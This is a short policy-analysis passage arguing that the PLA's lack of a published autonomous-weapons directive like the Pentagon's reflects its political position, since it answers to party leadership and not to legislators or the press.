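Most of the explanations don't account well for the lack of a published PLA rule like the Pentagon's directive. The Pentagon published its directive without inspections, without trusting Beijing and without revealing how any weapon works. It also kept most of its options, since the directive bans nothing. The PLA could do the same with little military disadvantage.

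That makes the army's political position the most likely reason. In a June 2026 letter obtained by DefenseScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm under a hastily rewritten directive (*Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The PLA answers to the party leadership, and no Chinese legislator or newspaper is known to have publicly asked it a comparable question. Foreign governments have asked for more openness, but their requests go to the Foreign Ministry, which can't order the PLA to publish anything.
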